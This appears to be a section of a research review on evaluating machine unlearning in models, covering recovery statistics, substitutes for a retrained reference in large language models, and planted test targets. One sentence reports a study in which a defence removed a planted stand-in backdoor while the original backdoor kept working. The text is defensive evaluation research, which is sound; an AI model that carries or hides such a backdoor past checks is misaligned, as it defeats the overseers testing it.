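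To check what a masked output hides, a developer can train a simple classifier on each model's features, as Gao and colleagues did, or run a membership audit like the one in *Learning with Unlearning*. With either method, the developer needs to compare the result with the retrained reference. *Gradient Concentration* also compares against a network with random weights, to show how much of the result comes from the images themselves. Concept saliency, used in the DistilBERT experiment, can't replace these tests because it doesn't measure how much of a concept remains.

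Averages can hide a partial return. Fazel and colleagues used their tangent-kernel prediction to sort 1,000 deleted facts into five equal groups, from the least to the most likely to return. The models' scores recovered by 0.159 on average, but the group averages ranged from 0.003 in the lowest group to 0.459 in the highest, so a fifth of the facts accounted for about 58% of the total recovery. A low overall average would be little protection for someone whose data fell in that group. It helps to report the worst group or class, and to score damaged, improved and unaffected abilities separately, as *Spectral Unforgetting* does.

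### Models too large to retrain

The reference run is usually impossible for a large language model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should then use the best available substitute and state what it does and doesn't approximate. They argue that without any such comparison, a low score is evidence that the model doesn't give the answer, but not that unlearning removed the data's influence.

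| Substitute | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only the stage that introduced the target | Whether a model without that stage's forget set would show the same rise | Leaves in place whatever earlier stages taught |
| Retraining a smaller model | Whether this kind of edit and repair tends to bring the target back | Larger models may behave differently |
| A checkpoint from before the forget set came in | What the model could do without the forget set | Also lacks everything else learned since |
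| Similar questions about things the model never learned | How much the repair improves answers to unfamiliar questions | The questions must be equally hard and truly unfamiliar |
| A planted target | Whether the edit and repair work on a target with known answers | The real target may behave differently |
| A statistical test of the outputs | Whether the deleted data still leave a trace | Does not measure whether the behaviour returned |

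Yoon and colleagues suggested the first three. Retraining one stage works best when the target came from fine-tuning, as it does in TOFU, and is of little use for dangerous knowledge from pretraining. An early checkpoint is easy to use if the developer kept one, and it can go through the same repair as the edited model. But it may learn more from the repair data than a fully trained reference would, because it has more left to learn. That would make the adjusted return too small.

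*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's responses to held-out examples as a guide to how it should treat forgotten ones. A developer could build on this idea by tracking the model's scores on questions about forgotten and unfamiliar things through the edit and the repair, then subtracting the rise on the unfamiliar questions from the rise on the forgotten ones. One advantage over a retrained reference is that the edit damages the model's general ability to answer both sets, so any rise from restoring that ability should largely cancel out.

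Testers could plant a target by teaching the model random birthdays for invented people before the edit. Nothing in the repair data could reveal these birthdays, so if repair raised the model's accuracy on them clearly above guessing, the information would have to come from the weights. A good result on the planted target would not guarantee a good result on the real one. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, a defence removed the backdoor that the researchers had planted as a stand-in but left the original working.

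The test in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) checks for statistical dependence in the unlearned model's own outputs and needs no second model. Its purpose is to protect privacy. Running it before and after a repair could show whether a trace of the deleted data had become easier to detect, but the developer would still have to test the behaviour itself.
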